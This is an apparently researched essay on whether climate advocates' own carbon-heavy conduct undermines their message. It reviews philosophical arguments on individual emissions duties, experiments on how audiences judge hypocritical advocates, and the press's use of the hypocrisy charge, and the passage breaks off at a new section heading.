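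Sometimes the advocate has no good alternative. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, a researcher recalls giving a seminar on how people perceive energy use. An audience member asked afterward why anyone should listen to a speaker who had flown there. The researcher is a vegetarian, lives close to work and has begun to decline some trips, but expects flying less to harm their academic career. They also live in a small college town and, without flying, would have to give up seeing friends and family.

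We would expect people in this position to cut only the emissions that are easy to cut, as this researcher apparently does, and to change their behaviour when their circumstances change. A man who drives in a town without buses should start taking the bus when he moves to a city that has them. If he keeps driving even though the bus is just as quick and costs less, he wasn't driving before because he lacked alternatives.

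### Weak will, distance and half-belief

A weak-willed believer does the wrong thing and regrets it. Beck gives the example of doctors who tell patients to stop smoking but admit that they have not managed to quit themselves. Such people make resolutions and break them, mostly when temptation is near. They should welcome arrangements that take the choice away, as a smoker who wants to quit has a reason to support a smoking ban at the office. Weakness of will explains eating a steak better than it explains buying a second home, which takes months of deliberate effort and offers many chances to reconsider.

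People also care less about harms that are far in the future. Economists describe this with a discount rate r, so that a loss of L dollars in t years counts as L/(1 + r)^t dollars today. A $100,000 loss fifty years from now counts as about $8,700 at a rate of 5 percent a year, and about $61,000 at 1 percent. A person with a high discount rate can fully believe that a catastrophe will happen in 2076 and still refuse to spend much on preventing it.

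People who heavily discount the future should do so in the rest of their lives too. Someone who ignores climate change because the harm is fifty years away should also neglect his pension and put off going to the dentist. If he has paid into a pension since he was 25, distance alone cannot explain why he ignores climate change. A better explanation may be that he will receive the pension himself, whereas most of the benefit from his restraint will go to strangers.

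People may also believe in a danger too weakly to justify the action critics expect. Suppose a family would lose $300,000 by staying in its house if a danger is real, and moving would cost $60,000. Moving saves money on average only if the danger is more than 20 percent likely. A father who thinks it is 10 percent likely should stay, but he can reasonably warn the neighbours, because that takes only an afternoon. Someone with a weak belief is likely to hedge his warnings and take only cheap precautions. If the father stays after telling the neighbours that disaster is certain, that is evidence that he exaggerated the danger, but not that he made it up.

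In other cases the belief is divided. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something involves being disposed to act, reason and feel in ways that fit it, as well as sincerely saying it. One of his examples is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes this or that she doesn't.

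A lecturer could be in this state about sea levels, able to defend every figure in public while planning to retire to a seaside town as if the coast would stay where it is. The mismatch should be greatest in his habits and first reactions, and shrink when someone makes him think about it. Whether he "really" believes then has no yes-or-no answer, but listeners don't need one if his lectures rest on evidence and his habits are just left over from before he read it. Habits occasionally reflect information that considered judgement lacks. A climber who calls a rope sound but will not put her weight on it may have noticed something she cannot name.

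### Do believers owe private restraint?

All of these explanations assume that believing in climate change requires people not to fly. Several philosophers who take climate change seriously deny this.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to reduce their emissions and concludes that none of them is both defensible and sufficient to establish such an obligation. His test case is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. He grants that it would be better not to, that people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and that those who do it regularly should perhaps feel guilty. He denies only that they have a duty to stop. He and a co-author later compared such a drive to plucking a single hair, which makes no difference to whether a person is bald.

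Even if emissions do damage only in steps, a driver who does not know where the next step lies cannot assume that a drive is harmless. Suppose that every millionth tonne triggers $200 million of damage. A given tonne would almost certainly do nothing, but it would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing $200 million of damage, so on average it would do $200 worth. Mark Budolfson, who disagrees with Sinnott-Armstrong's account, defends a principle that may survive this objection, namely that nobody has to do something that they know to be both burdensome and futile. But few drivers know that giving up a drive would be both.

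Johnson agrees that believers need not cut their own emissions to a sustainable level, but he insists that they have a duty to work for a collective agreement, such as a law, a tax or a treaty, and to obey it once it exists. He does not say how much time or effort this takes, since it is what Kant called an imperfect duty, one without a fixed amount. He objects to private restraint as the main response because it limits what people can tell each other. A herder who could call a meeting but merely keeps fewer sheep is hoping that the others will notice and copy her.

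In Johnson's hardest case, people throw pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent man. No single pebble harms him and no one person can save him by holding back, yet throwing one is plainly wrong. Johnson mainly replies that people have already agreed collectively not to help kill the innocent, whereas they had no such agreement about emissions. This makes the duty depend too much on what people happen to have agreed. Johnson himself mentions slavery as an ingrained practice that was wrong, and a person who objected to it before most others did was still right. If emissions contribute to deaths, the existing agreement about killing would seem to cover them too. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, partly addresses this problem. She accepts Johnson's analysis but adds that people who would otherwise contribute to a harm have a further duty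 to seek a collective solution, because they owe it to others to take reasonable precautions.

The philosopher Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 with an argument from integrity. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, defends a version of it and quotes her view that integrity recommends "congruence between one's actions and positions at the personal and political level". In his reconstruction, the argument runs:

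1. People have a duty, other things being equal, to work towards a political solution to climate change.
2. People ought to live with integrity, which means holding to their convictions and acting on them throughout their lives.
3. Someone who accepts both will also have to reduce her own emissions, unless she is already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of her.

The exception covers an activist who puts all her energy into politics, and Hedberg allows Gore his campaign tours as well.

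The argument does not justify treating one way of being consistent as the only way. Someone who wants higher taxes does not lack integrity for failing to send the treasury voluntary cheques. Likewise, someone who wants a law on emissions can live out that commitment by campaigning for it. Hedberg's comparison with a plantation owner who calls for abolition while owning slaves does not settle the matter, because freeing even one person achieves a good deal by itself, and Johnson denies that cancelling a flight does.

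Hedberg also borrows the case of an old woman in Nazi Germany who protests against the persecution of Jews, knowing this will achieve nothing and bring her harassment. She is admirable, and the case shows that usefulness is not the only thing that matters in a moral act. But her protest is public, so it fits Johnson's political duty at least as well as it fits private restraint.

Hourdequin's position is milder than critics of campaigners who fly might hope. In her interview with Marshall, *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, she warned against using integrity as a "cudgel" against people who drive a sick child home from school or occasionally fly to see their parents. She asks people who consume more than they need for a good life to treat their own cuts as one part of a wider social change. Johnson had already accepted in 2003 that private cuts could test new ways of living and help convince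 others of an organiser's sincerity. In his 2011 reply to her, *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, he agreed that people ought to make limited reductions to support their main duty, which is to organise. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much restraint people owe and whether it has value apart from its political uses.

Beck also thinks that private and political duties complement each other, partly because the laws that campaigners want would change how everybody lives. But he ties hypocrisy to pretence, so on his account a campaigner with a large carbon footprint is not a hypocrite as long as she is honest about how she lives. She also doesn't exempt herself from a standard when she criticises a government, because she is judging how it does a government's job, not how people should live at home.

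Beck thinks it is better to keep a standard and admit falling short of it than to avoid hypocrisy the easier way, by declaring that private conduct doesn't matter. He judges people by their environmental integrity, which he defines as a stable disposition to minimise environmental harm where this is reasonably possible and does not conflict with other duties. Integrity comes in degrees, so an activist who hides a single flight after pledging not to fly for personal travel is less at fault than a politician who makes climate pledges and secretly funds his campaign with fossil fuel money. "Reasonably possible" is vague enough that two honest people could apply it to the same holiday and disagree.

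People who plainly accept the danger disagree about whether they must fly less, so flying is poor evidence that someone doubts the danger. But Sinnott-Armstrong, Johnson, Hourdequin, Hedberg and Beck all accept some duty to support political action, so a believer who also fails to do that cannot cite any of them as a defense.

### Which conduct is diagnostic?

Conduct is evidence of belief if believers and unbelievers behave differently. Lack of alternatives, weak will, discounting of the future and faint belief excuse people from acts that take a lot of money or effort much better than from acts that take little. The collective action problem excuses people from acts that work only if others join in. An act that would be worth doing anyway, such as insulating a draughty house to save money, doesn't separate believers from anyone else. Inaction is therefore most telling when the act would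 take little money or effort, would work even if done alone, and would be useful only if the danger is real.

Suppose that 95 percent of sincere believers take some easy precaution, and 20 percent of other people do. Someone who does not believe is then 16 times as likely as a believer to skip it (80 percent against 5), so skipping it is strong evidence of disbelief. Taking it is weaker evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio of just under 5, and a fraud can easily do it for show. When an act requires a large sacrifice, performing it is strong evidence of belief, because hardly anyone does so without believing, but not performing it is weak evidence of disbelief, because many sincere people won't do it either.

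| Conduct | Cheap? | Effective alone? | Useful only if the danger is real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up flights | Often not | Barely | Mostly |
| Voting for action on the danger | Yes | Seldom, but the stakes are large | Partly |
| Donating to work on the danger | As cheap as the donor likes | Yes, in proportion | Yes, if the recipient does little else |
| Insuring against a local loss | Usually | Yes | Yes |
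| Moving away from a local danger | Rarely | Yes | Mostly |
| Ceasing to save for retirement | No | Yes | Yes, and only if it comes soon |

Critics of climate campaigners mention flying more than any other conduct, but it is among the weakest evidence of what the campaigners believe. Giving up flying can mean losing a career or missing a family visit, and one person's choice makes no noticeable difference to the climate. A flight is stronger evidence if the traveller could have taken an equally good train or had called flying itself a serious wrong.

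A single vote seldom decides anything, but its average effect can be large. Johnson treats voting differently from private restraint because it is part of a collective effort, but that does not make one vote any more likely to be decisive. Suppose that a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and that the winner would cut American emissions by 1 percent for four years. That is about 200 million tonnes, or an average of 20 tonnes per vote, which is more than the typical American emits in a year. These figures are invented, but they lend some support to the argument Maltais (2013) makes in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green* that people should at least vote green. A person who calls a danger the greatest of the age but won't take an hour to vote on it invites doubt. Votes for a party that opposes action are harder to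 interpret, because parties stand for many things at once, and with a secret ballot the listener usually has only the speaker's word. Legislators vote in public, and their votes count for far more.

Donations are more telling because the donor can choose the amount, and even a small sum pays for some work whether or not anybody else gives. A rich advocate who has never given anything to work on the danger has few of the usual excuses, though a poor one may give time instead. Some donors give to improve their reputations, so a large gift to an institution that puts the donor's name on the building is less persuasive than a quiet one to an obscure research group.

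Where it is available, insurance comes closest to passing every test. Suppose flood cover costs $600 a year and would pay out $200,000. It is worth buying on average if the yearly chance of such a flood is above 0.3 percent. A homeowner who tells everyone the chance is 1 percent should think it a bargain. If he can afford it and still goes without, he probably doesn't believe his own figure or hasn't got round to the paperwork. Having a policy is weaker evidence of belief, since mortgage lenders often require one. The test also doesn't work for a catastrophe that would ruin the insurer too.

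Moving house protects the family that moves, whatever everyone else does, but it is so expensive and disruptive that staying put is weak evidence of what a family believes. If a family is moving anyway, and two houses suit them equally well at the same price, choosing the one on the flood plain is better evidence of their beliefs than staying twenty years in a house they already owned. This test does not apply to a danger that would reach everywhere, because there is nowhere to move to.

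People who predict that the world will end soon can save for retirement without being hypocrites. Someone who puts a 20 percent chance on catastrophe before she retires still sees an 80 percent chance that it won't happen, in which case she will want the money. If she stopped saving, that would be strong evidence that she means what she says, because she could be left short of money if she were wrong, but continuing to save is consistent with real fear. It is awkward only for someone who claims to be nearly certain that catastrophe will come within ten years and keeps making voluntary payments into an account he cannot touch for twenty.

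## How do audiences respond to advocates who do not follow their own advice?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question by describing a fictional advocate to people, varying how the advocate lives, and asking for their reactions. In these experiments, inconsistent advocates lose a lot of trust and some of their power to persuade. It is much less clear whether audiences also come to doubt the danger, because the main experiments did not measure that.

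### The climate researcher with the large house

Shahzeen Attari of Indiana University is the researcher who wrote in Behavioral Scientist about the audience member who challenged her for flying to a seminar. In 2016, with David Krantz and Elke Weber, both of Columbia University, she published two online surveys on how much such conduct matters to an audience. Participants imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher, who explained that individual actions add up and advised the audience to cut their energy use. They then read one of 18 descriptions of the researcher. In one, he had a large home with high bills, had not switched to a slightly more expensive green energy provider and had not bought efficient appliances. In another, he had a modest home with low bills and had done both.

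Participants said how far they agreed with six statements about the researcher. Four were favourable: his behaviour matched his advice, his advocacy was sincere, he had good reasons for his behaviour, and his advice was good. The other two were that the participant did not trust his authority on climate science and doubted his credibility. The experimenters combined the answers into a score from -1 to +1. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, a follow-up by Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), reports that when an audience member's question revealed his energy use, the thrifty researcher averaged +0.55 and the wasteful one 0.00.

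Undark's *To Be Heard, Climate Scientists Must Practice What They Preach* put the number of participants at about 5,000. The comparison between +0.55 and 0.00 used far fewer, probably around 600, since Attari and colleagues describe their later sample of 3,646 as about six times larger.

Flying hurt a researcher's credibility less than wasting energy at home did, although flying makes up more of a typical researcher's carbon footprint. Attari suggested to Undark that people know researchers often have to fly for work. If that is the reason, participants were reasoning fairly well, since a scientist has fewer excuses for not buying efficient appliances. Home energy use affected credibility whether or not participants considered climate change very important.

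The follow-up tested whether the researcher's conduct also affects support for laws and public spending. In May 2017, 3,646 American adults took part through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people to do small tasks. In each version of the talk, the researcher gave the same advice about personal energy use and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone then asked about his home, and he described either a modest one or a large one with a high energy bill. The experimenters randomly assigned about 300 participants to each of the 12 combinations.

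The researcher who used little energy had an average credibility rating of +0.51, compared with +0.07 for the one who wasted it. Recommending nuclear power or a stable population also lowered the researcher's credibility somewhat, but energy use had about six times as large an effect. Support for the policies changed far less. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), it was usually about 0.2 points lower when the wasteful researcher made the recommendation. That is 5 percent of the scale, compared with 22 percent for the gap in credibility. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference in support was only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

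### What the credibility score measures

The credibility score exaggerates how much people's trust in the researcher's knowledge fell. One of its six statements was that his behaviour matched his advice, which was plainly false in the wasteful version. Moving from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone would lower a participant's score by a third of a point, and the whole gap was only 0.44. The statement that he had good reasons for his behaviour raises the same problem. Participants could disagree with both statements and still think he knew his climate science, and the combined score does not show how many did.

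Attari and colleagues also report that participants who found the researcher more credible were more willing to act. In their fitted model, the share of people who intended to save energy at home rises from 32 percent at the lowest credibility score to 92 percent at the highest. Among participants who heard the case for a carbon tax, 26 of the 34 who rated the researcher's credibility below -0.5 opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who rated it above +0.75 supported the tax.

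These figures compare people who had different opinions of the researcher, which the experimenters did not assign. Someone who already wants a carbon tax will probably think better of a man who recommends one. Participants also answered questions about policies and intentions before they rated him, so some may have rejected his advice first and then marked him down to justify it. The experimenters did control his house, but it moved his average credibility only from +0.51 to +0.07. On a standard logistic curve through the two reported endpoints, that change would lower the share intending to save energy from about 84 percent to about 72 percent, even if credibility caused the whole pattern.

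### Researchers who change their ways

In March 2016, Attari and colleagues ran another survey, with 1,772 participants, to see whether a researcher can win back lost credibility. The researcher either flew all over the world or used a lot of energy at home, and participants learned that he had not changed, had partly reformed, or had completely reformed. In the flying versions, partial reform meant two flights a year to give talks, and complete reform meant none. In the home versions, partial reform meant installing efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat. Complete reform added a smaller house, better insulation and windows, and solar panels.

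Participants found researchers who had not reformed about as credible as the high-footprint researchers in the first experiment, and those who had partly or completely reformed about as credible as the low-footprint ones. Participants seem to have judged the researcher by how he lives now and forgiven what he did before.

It is surprising that light bulbs and a thermostat were enough, since nothing in that version says he moved out of the large house. Participants may have cared more about whether he was trying than about how much carbon he emitted, which makes sense if they were judging his sincerity by his conduct. But they also read that he was "very active in decreasing his home energy use", so they may simply have accepted that description. The comparison with researchers who had always had low footprints is less secure than the rest, because it uses participants from a different survey.

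### Can an advocate be too good?

Exemplary conduct may not help an advocate, because people can resent those whose conduct seems to reproach their own. Researchers call this do-gooder derogation, and *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) reviews examples of it. People disparage vegetarians and those who speak up against prejudice. Patients may avoid doctors who live very healthily because they expect the doctors to judge them. Consumers who mention their own green habits while campaigning for less packaging can annoy the people they are trying to persuade.

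Sparkman and Attari tested inconsistency and do-gooder derogation together. In November 2018, they recruited 2,362 people through Mechanical Turk and dropped 158 whose answers or locations suggested that they were not in the United States. The rest read about Katherine Branner, who recommends a programme that supplies a home with renewable energy for about 10 percent more than the standard price. She was either a leading scientist giving a public talk or a neighbour, and she described one of three ways of life:

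- The highly sustainable Branner has a home in the top 1 percent for energy efficiency, eats no meat or cheese and always avoids flying.
- The somewhat sustainable Branner has a home in the top 50 percent, has cut down on meat and avoids flying when she can.
- The unsustainable Branner has a home in the bottom 5 percent, eats a lot of meat and has thought about flying less without doing anything about it.

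On the same scale from -1 to +1, with one extra statement, the unsustainable Branner's credibility averaged 0.24, compared with 0.57 for the somewhat sustainable Branner and 0.56 for the highly sustainable one. The gap between the unsustainable and somewhat sustainable versions is a Cohen's d of about 1, which means it was about as large as the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

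Participants also said how likely they were to look into the renewable programme, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Here the differences were again much smaller. The averages were 2.73 for the unsustainable Branner, 3.06 for the somewhat sustainable one and 2.96 for the highly sustainable one. Her way of life mattered more when she was a scientist:

| Interest in the programme (1 to 5) | Unsustainable | Somewhat sustainable | Highly sustainable |
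|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 2.57 | 3.08 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.95 |

In Sparkman and Attari's study, the penalty for hypocrisy was large enough to cancel any benefit of expertise. Overall, a scientist aroused no more interest than a neighbour, and participants found her slightly less credible. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard than they do their own peers. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that how competent a hypocrite seems affects how much outrage the hypocrisy provokes, even when the competence lies in an unrelated area.

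Unlike the other two versions of Branner, the unsustainable one had not signed up for the programme she was recommending. Participants may have reacted more to that than to her diet and draughty house. A version in which she had signed up but still flew and ate meat would separate the two explanations.

This experiment provides only weak evidence of do-gooder derogation. Interest was 0.1 points lower for the highly sustainable Branner than for the somewhat sustainable one, and if there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Sparkman and Attari had predicted more resentment of a neighbour, since people compare themselves with those close to them, but the drop was about the same whether or not Branner was a neighbour. They describe no questions about whether participants disliked Branner or felt judged by her. The experiment does show that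 being highly sustainable gave her no advantage over being somewhat sustainable, although participants noticed that her footprint was smaller.

### Disliked for a false signal

An advocate's conduct affects an audience, possibly because people dislike any mismatch between words and deeds, dislike deception, or conclude that the advocate doesn't believe the advice. These explanations predict different reactions to an advocate who admits the mismatch.

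*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* argues that people dislike hypocrites because they are deceptive. By condemning a bad act, hypocrites falsely imply that they don't do it themselves. The paper's first two studies found that condemning an act makes a speaker seem morally good, and does so more convincingly than saying "I don't do that". The third study compared people who gave this impression falsely by condemning an act with people who did so by denying that they did it. In one scenario, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Becky either says that this is wrong, says that she doesn't do it, or says nothing. Then she goes home and downloads music illegally.

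The 451 participants rated her and three similar characters on sliding scales for traits such as trustworthiness, honesty and likeability. Characters who had said nothing averaged 45 points, liars who had misrepresented their own conduct averaged 36, and hypocrites who had condemned the act averaged 32. When 338 other people later judged the same scenarios, liars again scored much lower than characters who had said nothing, at 36 points against 47, but hypocrites scored 35, not meaningfully different from liars. The second sample was too small to detect a gap as narrow as the original four points, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that people like hypocrites even less than liars.

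The fourth study, the most important one for advocates, introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, lead author Jillian Jordan said that participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. She concluded that false signalling might account for all of the dislike. A fifth study tested whether confession in general makes people likeable. Participants were not as forgiving of hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated fault, so the admission has to correct the false impression.

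A theoretical model offers a possible reason for this reaction. The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes how Schaefer and Jeffers used game theory to study how much blame it takes to deter people from sending false moral signals. To use invented numbers, if a reputation for virtue is worth 10 to a person and one faker in four gets caught, faking is worthwhile unless the penalty for being caught is more than 40. When the penalty is high enough, people find it safer to send honest signals, and listeners can rely on what they hear. Blaming someone who has already admitted the fault would not serve this purpose. The model suggests a possible purpose for blame, but it is not evidence that people blame hypocrites for this reason.

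Admitting a fault is different from lowering the standard. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. Participants penalised speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved consistently with that view, more than hypocrites who took an absolute stand against lying. The honest hypocrites in Jordan's study admitted to the act but still called it wrong, so they did not weaken the rule. A campaigner who says "flying does harm, and I still do it" might therefore be better received than one who says "some flying is fine", even though the second campaigner is the consistent one.

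In the climate experiments, however, advocates lost a great deal of credibility even when they were candid. The wasteful researcher described his large house truthfully when asked, and Branner volunteered all her failings. The results probably differ because the two lines of research measured different things. Jordan and her colleagues asked what kind of person the hypocrite was, while Attari and her colleagues asked mainly whether an adviser was sincere and worth listening to. A person can be decent about failing to follow their own advice and still give others a reason to wonder whether the advice is any good.

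### Acts that an unbeliever would avoid

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people look to a speaker's actions for evidence of what the speaker believes. Anyone can say that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, but someone who thought it was poisonous would be unlikely to eat it. A listener therefore learns much more about the speaker's belief from seeing the speaker eat the mushroom than from hearing the claim. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They are a kind of costly signal, an act that shows belief because someone without that belief would have too much to lose by doing it.

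In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (*Nature*, 2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the theory outside the laboratory. Between 2012 and 2015, towns in Connecticut ran a campaign called Solarize, which offered residents group prices on solar panels for a limited time. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" to promote the offer. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the campaign themselves. In the near-final draft of the paper, which covers 56 towns with 1.4 million residents, these ambassadors recruited 38 percent more residents than the others did. The draft's main statistical model puts the difference at about 19 extra installations per town (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 34).

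A keen ambassador might both install panels and campaign harder, and a good local installer might persuade both the ambassador and the neighbours. Kraft-Todd and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that some ambassadors' roofs were too shaded or badly angled for panels. A roof's suitability affects whether its owner can install panels, but probably not how hard the owner campaigns. Using only the variation in ambassadors' decisions that roofs could explain, they estimated about 27 extra installations, with an interval from 10 to 45. The method would fail if ambassadors with shaded roofs tended to live in towns where everyone had a shaded roof, but the main result held after adjusting for the number of suitable homes in each town.

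The team then ran three randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 200 people read about an ambassador who either had or had not installed panels through the campaign. They rated how likely they were to install panels themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 5.06 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if he had not (d = 0.75). They also answered 12 questions about what they thought the ambassador really believed about the benefits of Solarize, and their answers could statistically account for nearly all of the difference.

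The second experiment, with 399 participants, tested the effect of the ambassador's beliefs separately from that of his behavior. Participants imagined overhearing him say in confidence whether he thought home solar power was worthwhile. Their likelihood of installing panels averaged 5.20 if he thought it was and 2.40 if he did not. Once they knew his private opinion, whether he had installed panels himself made only a small difference (4.00 against 3.60).

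| Ambassador | Participants' likelihood of installing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Did not install, but privately believes in solar power | 4.89 |
| Installed, but privately does not believe in it | 2.46 |

An ambassador who believed in solar panels but had not installed them was far more persuasive than one who had installed them but privately disparaged them. Kraft-Todd and colleagues conclude from this that people did not ignore the ambassador merely because they disliked hypocrites. The result does show that a mismatch between words and deeds mattered much less than apparent sincerity. But the ambassador who privately disparaged his panels was also deceiving the public, which gave participants a reason to dislike him as well as a reason to doubt solar power. The effects of these two reasons can't be separated in this experiment.

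Solar panels are also a favourable case for the theory. Thanks to subsidies, most owners start saving money after a few years, so an ambassador who does not install them is turning down what he himself calls a good deal. This is not true of a campaigner who keeps flying. The third experiment, with 1,206 participants, partly addressed this by testing less attractive acts: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only used goods. Advocates who did these things themselves were again more persuasive, but the average effect (d = 0.33) was less than half that for solar panels in the first experiment.

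People can also persuade others without acting themselves. *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision* (Kessler, 2017) found that giving people an easy way to announce their support for a charity raised donations by $865 per workplace campaign, or 16 percent of average giving. The announcements did not bind anyone to give, but colleagues who read them did not know that a supporter had failed to donate, whereas participants in the solar experiments knew that the ambassador had not installed solar panels.

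### Trust, compliance and belief in the danger

A headline that says people are less likely to "believe" inconsistent scientists could mean that people trust the scientists less, are less willing to follow their advice, or doubt the danger itself. The experiments provide considerably more evidence about some of these effects than others.

| Experiments | Trust in the speaker | Willingness to follow the advice | Belief that the danger exists |
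|---|---|---|---|
| Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016 | +0.55 for a thrifty researcher, 0.00 for a wasteful one | Intentions to save energy, fly less and use public transport | Not an outcome |
| Attari and colleagues, 2017 survey | +0.51 and +0.07 | The same intentions, and support for policies (about 0.2 points lower on a 5-point scale) | Asked, but used only as a background variable |
| Sparkman and Attari | 0.57 for a somewhat sustainable advocate, 0.24 for an unsustainable one | Interest in renewable energy (3.06 and 2.73 out of 5) | Asked, but used only as a background variable |
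| *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* | Moral character only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kraft-Todd and colleagues | What the advocate seemed to believe | Actual installations, and intentions | Not measured |

After participants read about the researcher's house, Attari and colleagues asked them whether climate change was happening. They used the answers to help explain who found the researcher credible, but did not report whether people who read about the wasteful researcher were less sure of climate change. Their data are public, so somebody could check. Using the answers as a background variable also assumes that the story did not affect those answers. If it did, the analysis would hide part of the story's effect.

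Sparkman and Attari came a little closer by adding the statement "I believe the information Katherine Branner told me is true". But they combined it with six other statements in the credibility score, and the information included a sales pitch for an energy programme.

A well-known line of experiments suggests one way an advocate's conduct could affect belief in the danger. People in a room filling with smoke tend to assume that nothing is urgent if the others stay in their seats. An audience might draw the same conclusion from an advocate who warns of an emergency and does nothing about it. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and it concerns how urgent the danger seems more than whether the audience believes it is real.

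Most people have heard about climate change from many sources, so one advocate's hypocrisy probably has little effect on whether they believe in it. None of these experiments involved a danger the audience had never heard of. Conduct might matter more in that case, because a single speaker's word may be most of the evidence the audience has.

### From online surveys to real audiences

Participants in these surveys read a short text, much of it about the advocate's way of life. Within a few minutes, they read the advice of the researcher with the large house, learned from him that he ignored it, and were asked whether his behaviour matched it. Real audiences often know nothing about how a speaker lives, so the experiments probably overstate how much hypocrisy weakens an average lecture. They could also understate the damage to someone like Gore, whose opponents publicised his electricity bill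 for years. Sparkman and Attari point out that people may react differently when they learn about an advocate's conduct from a third party rather than from the advocate.

Most of the participants were American, and those in the climate surveys were all recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the 2017 survey, the median age was 34, and about 40 percent of participants called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, compared with about 14 percent who chose conservative or extremely conservative. This imbalance may not have affected the results much, because political orientation had little effect on how credible participants found the researcher once Attari and colleagues accounted for participants' opinions about climate change. But the surveys can't show how people would react in countries with different ideas about hypocrisy or different arguments about the climate.

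Saying one intends to save energy is also much easier than saving it. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the stated intentions relate to later behaviour, or how long the loss of credibility lasts. They cite research that found legislators far more responsive to organised activists than to public opinion, so support for a policy in a survey may not lead to a law.

The Solarize study avoids several of these problems because residents spent their own money on real panels. But it measured whether neighbours bought a subsidised product that would benefit them, and the ambassadors were not asking anyone to believe in a catastrophe.

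## How has the charge of hypocrisy been used in the dispute over climate change?

Outside experiments, audiences usually learn about an advocate's conduct from someone who has a motive for telling them. In the climate dispute, newspaper columnists, coal lobbyists and climate campaigners have all made the charge of hypocrisy. Some use it to argue that the danger is exaggerated, some that nothing can be done, and some that governments should keep their promises.

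### Four uses in the newspapers

For *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?*, Shane Gunster, a communication researcher at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and three colleagues searched a news database for items published between January 2005 and August 2015 that mentioned hypocrisy together with climate change or global warming. They chose three newspapers each from Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly because those papers had the most results or the largest circulation. They found 892 items that explicitly linked the two subjects.

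Gunster and colleagues were surprised to find that more of the press items using the charge of hypocrisy supported climate action than opposed it (396 against 315). However, the *Guardian* supplied 128 of the supportive items and only 2 of the opposing ones. Without it, opposing items would outnumber supportive ones by 313 to 268. The totals are therefore weak evidence about the press in general, but both sides clearly use the charge often.

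The researchers then read the items closely, concentrating on columnists, and distinguished four kinds of hypocrisy talk. The most familiar is outrage at an advocate's lifestyle. When Prince Charles flew to a sporting event by helicopter, the *Sun* ran the headline "What a Charlie". Andrew Bolt, a columnist for Melbourne's *Herald-Sun*, called global warming "an apocalyptic faith" whose preachers demand sacrifices they find too painful to make themselves. According to Gunster and colleagues, such pieces follow a formula. The writer makes the advocate's message sound like personal advice even if it was mainly about laws, picks a luxury most readers cannot afford, and treats that luxury as a free choice.

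Advocates can lose credibility whether they keep a high-carbon lifestyle or give it up. One reader told the *Globe and Mail* that he would take them more seriously when they gave up their cars, air conditioners and oversized homes. But the environmental writer Mark Lynas said that the activists he knew who refused to fly looked "prim and obsessive" and out of touch with ordinary people.

Opponents of climate action also use the charge of hypocrisy to encourage cynicism about institutions. In 2005 the *Washington Post* columnist Robert Samuelson wrote that politicians were only pretending to save the planet. He argued that lowering emissions would require them to suppress driving and electricity use, and that voters would not accept this. Ten years later, Peter Foster of Canada's *National Post* went further, advising sceptical governments to go on "playing the hypocritical game" in climate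 negotiations until everyone saw through it.

Supporters of climate action criticise the same institutions to make them act. In 2008 Greenpeace attacked the British government for running a supposedly progressive climate programme while backing a third runway at Heathrow. These critics often propose alternatives. In 2007 a business columnist accused the Canadian government of hypocrisy and recommended stricter building codes, more rail freight and subsidised insulation for poor households.

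Samuelson and Greenpeace would agree that governments promise more than they do, but they disagree about whether governments could do what they promise, which depends on technology, cost and voters. Samuelson was too pessimistic about electricity, at least in Britain, which closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 without rationing power. His argument is more convincing for driving and flying.

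The remaining kind of hypocrisy talk, which the researchers call reflexive, comes from advocates who examine their own conduct. In 2007 the *Toronto Star* asked activists camped at Heathrow about their own flights. Alex Harvey, a Canadian student at the University of East Anglia, admitted flying home to British Columbia after three years away from her family. She worried that the question made the protest look like an attack on individuals, when its target was a government that wanted people to change their light bulbs while it planned to double air traffic. But she said that guilt about the flight was part of her politics.

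Gunster and colleagues consider these confessions the most productive kind, because they get people talking about how private choices depend on public ones. They may be right, but the study did not test how readers responded. The experiments on honest hypocrites suggest that Harvey's candour raised readers' opinion of her character more than it raised her authority as an adviser.

### The hypocrite's trap

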